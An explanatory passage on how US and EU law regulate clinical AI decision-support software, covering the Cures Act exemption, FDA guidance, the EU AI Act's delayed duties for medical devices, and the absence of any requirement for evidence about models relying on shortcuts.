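US law has more rules about decision-support software than about what a clinician may demand to know. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so a model that reads X-rays is generally a device.

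The FDA's guidance on decision support recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, data and validation results. These recommendations don't give clinicians a right to see particular tests. Malcom and Smith describe the aim as letting clinicians review the underlying reasoning. A fluent explanation could appear to achieve this without naming what the model used.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk. Developers must give hospitals instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups and the data used to train it. The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias.

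As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. Until then, hospitals depend on the EU's older device rules, which require clinical evidence of safety and performance.

Neither law specifically requires evidence about shortcuts. The AI Act comes closest, because developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health. But it doesn't require them to compare matched patients, hide parts of an image, or give clinicians the results. Ud Din and colleagues warn that many such rules assume any explanation makes a model safer, which the evidence doesn't support.

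When a hospital buys a model, it could require the developer to list the shortcuts they looked for and, for each one, to report the model's accuracy among patients for whom relying on it would give the wrong answer.
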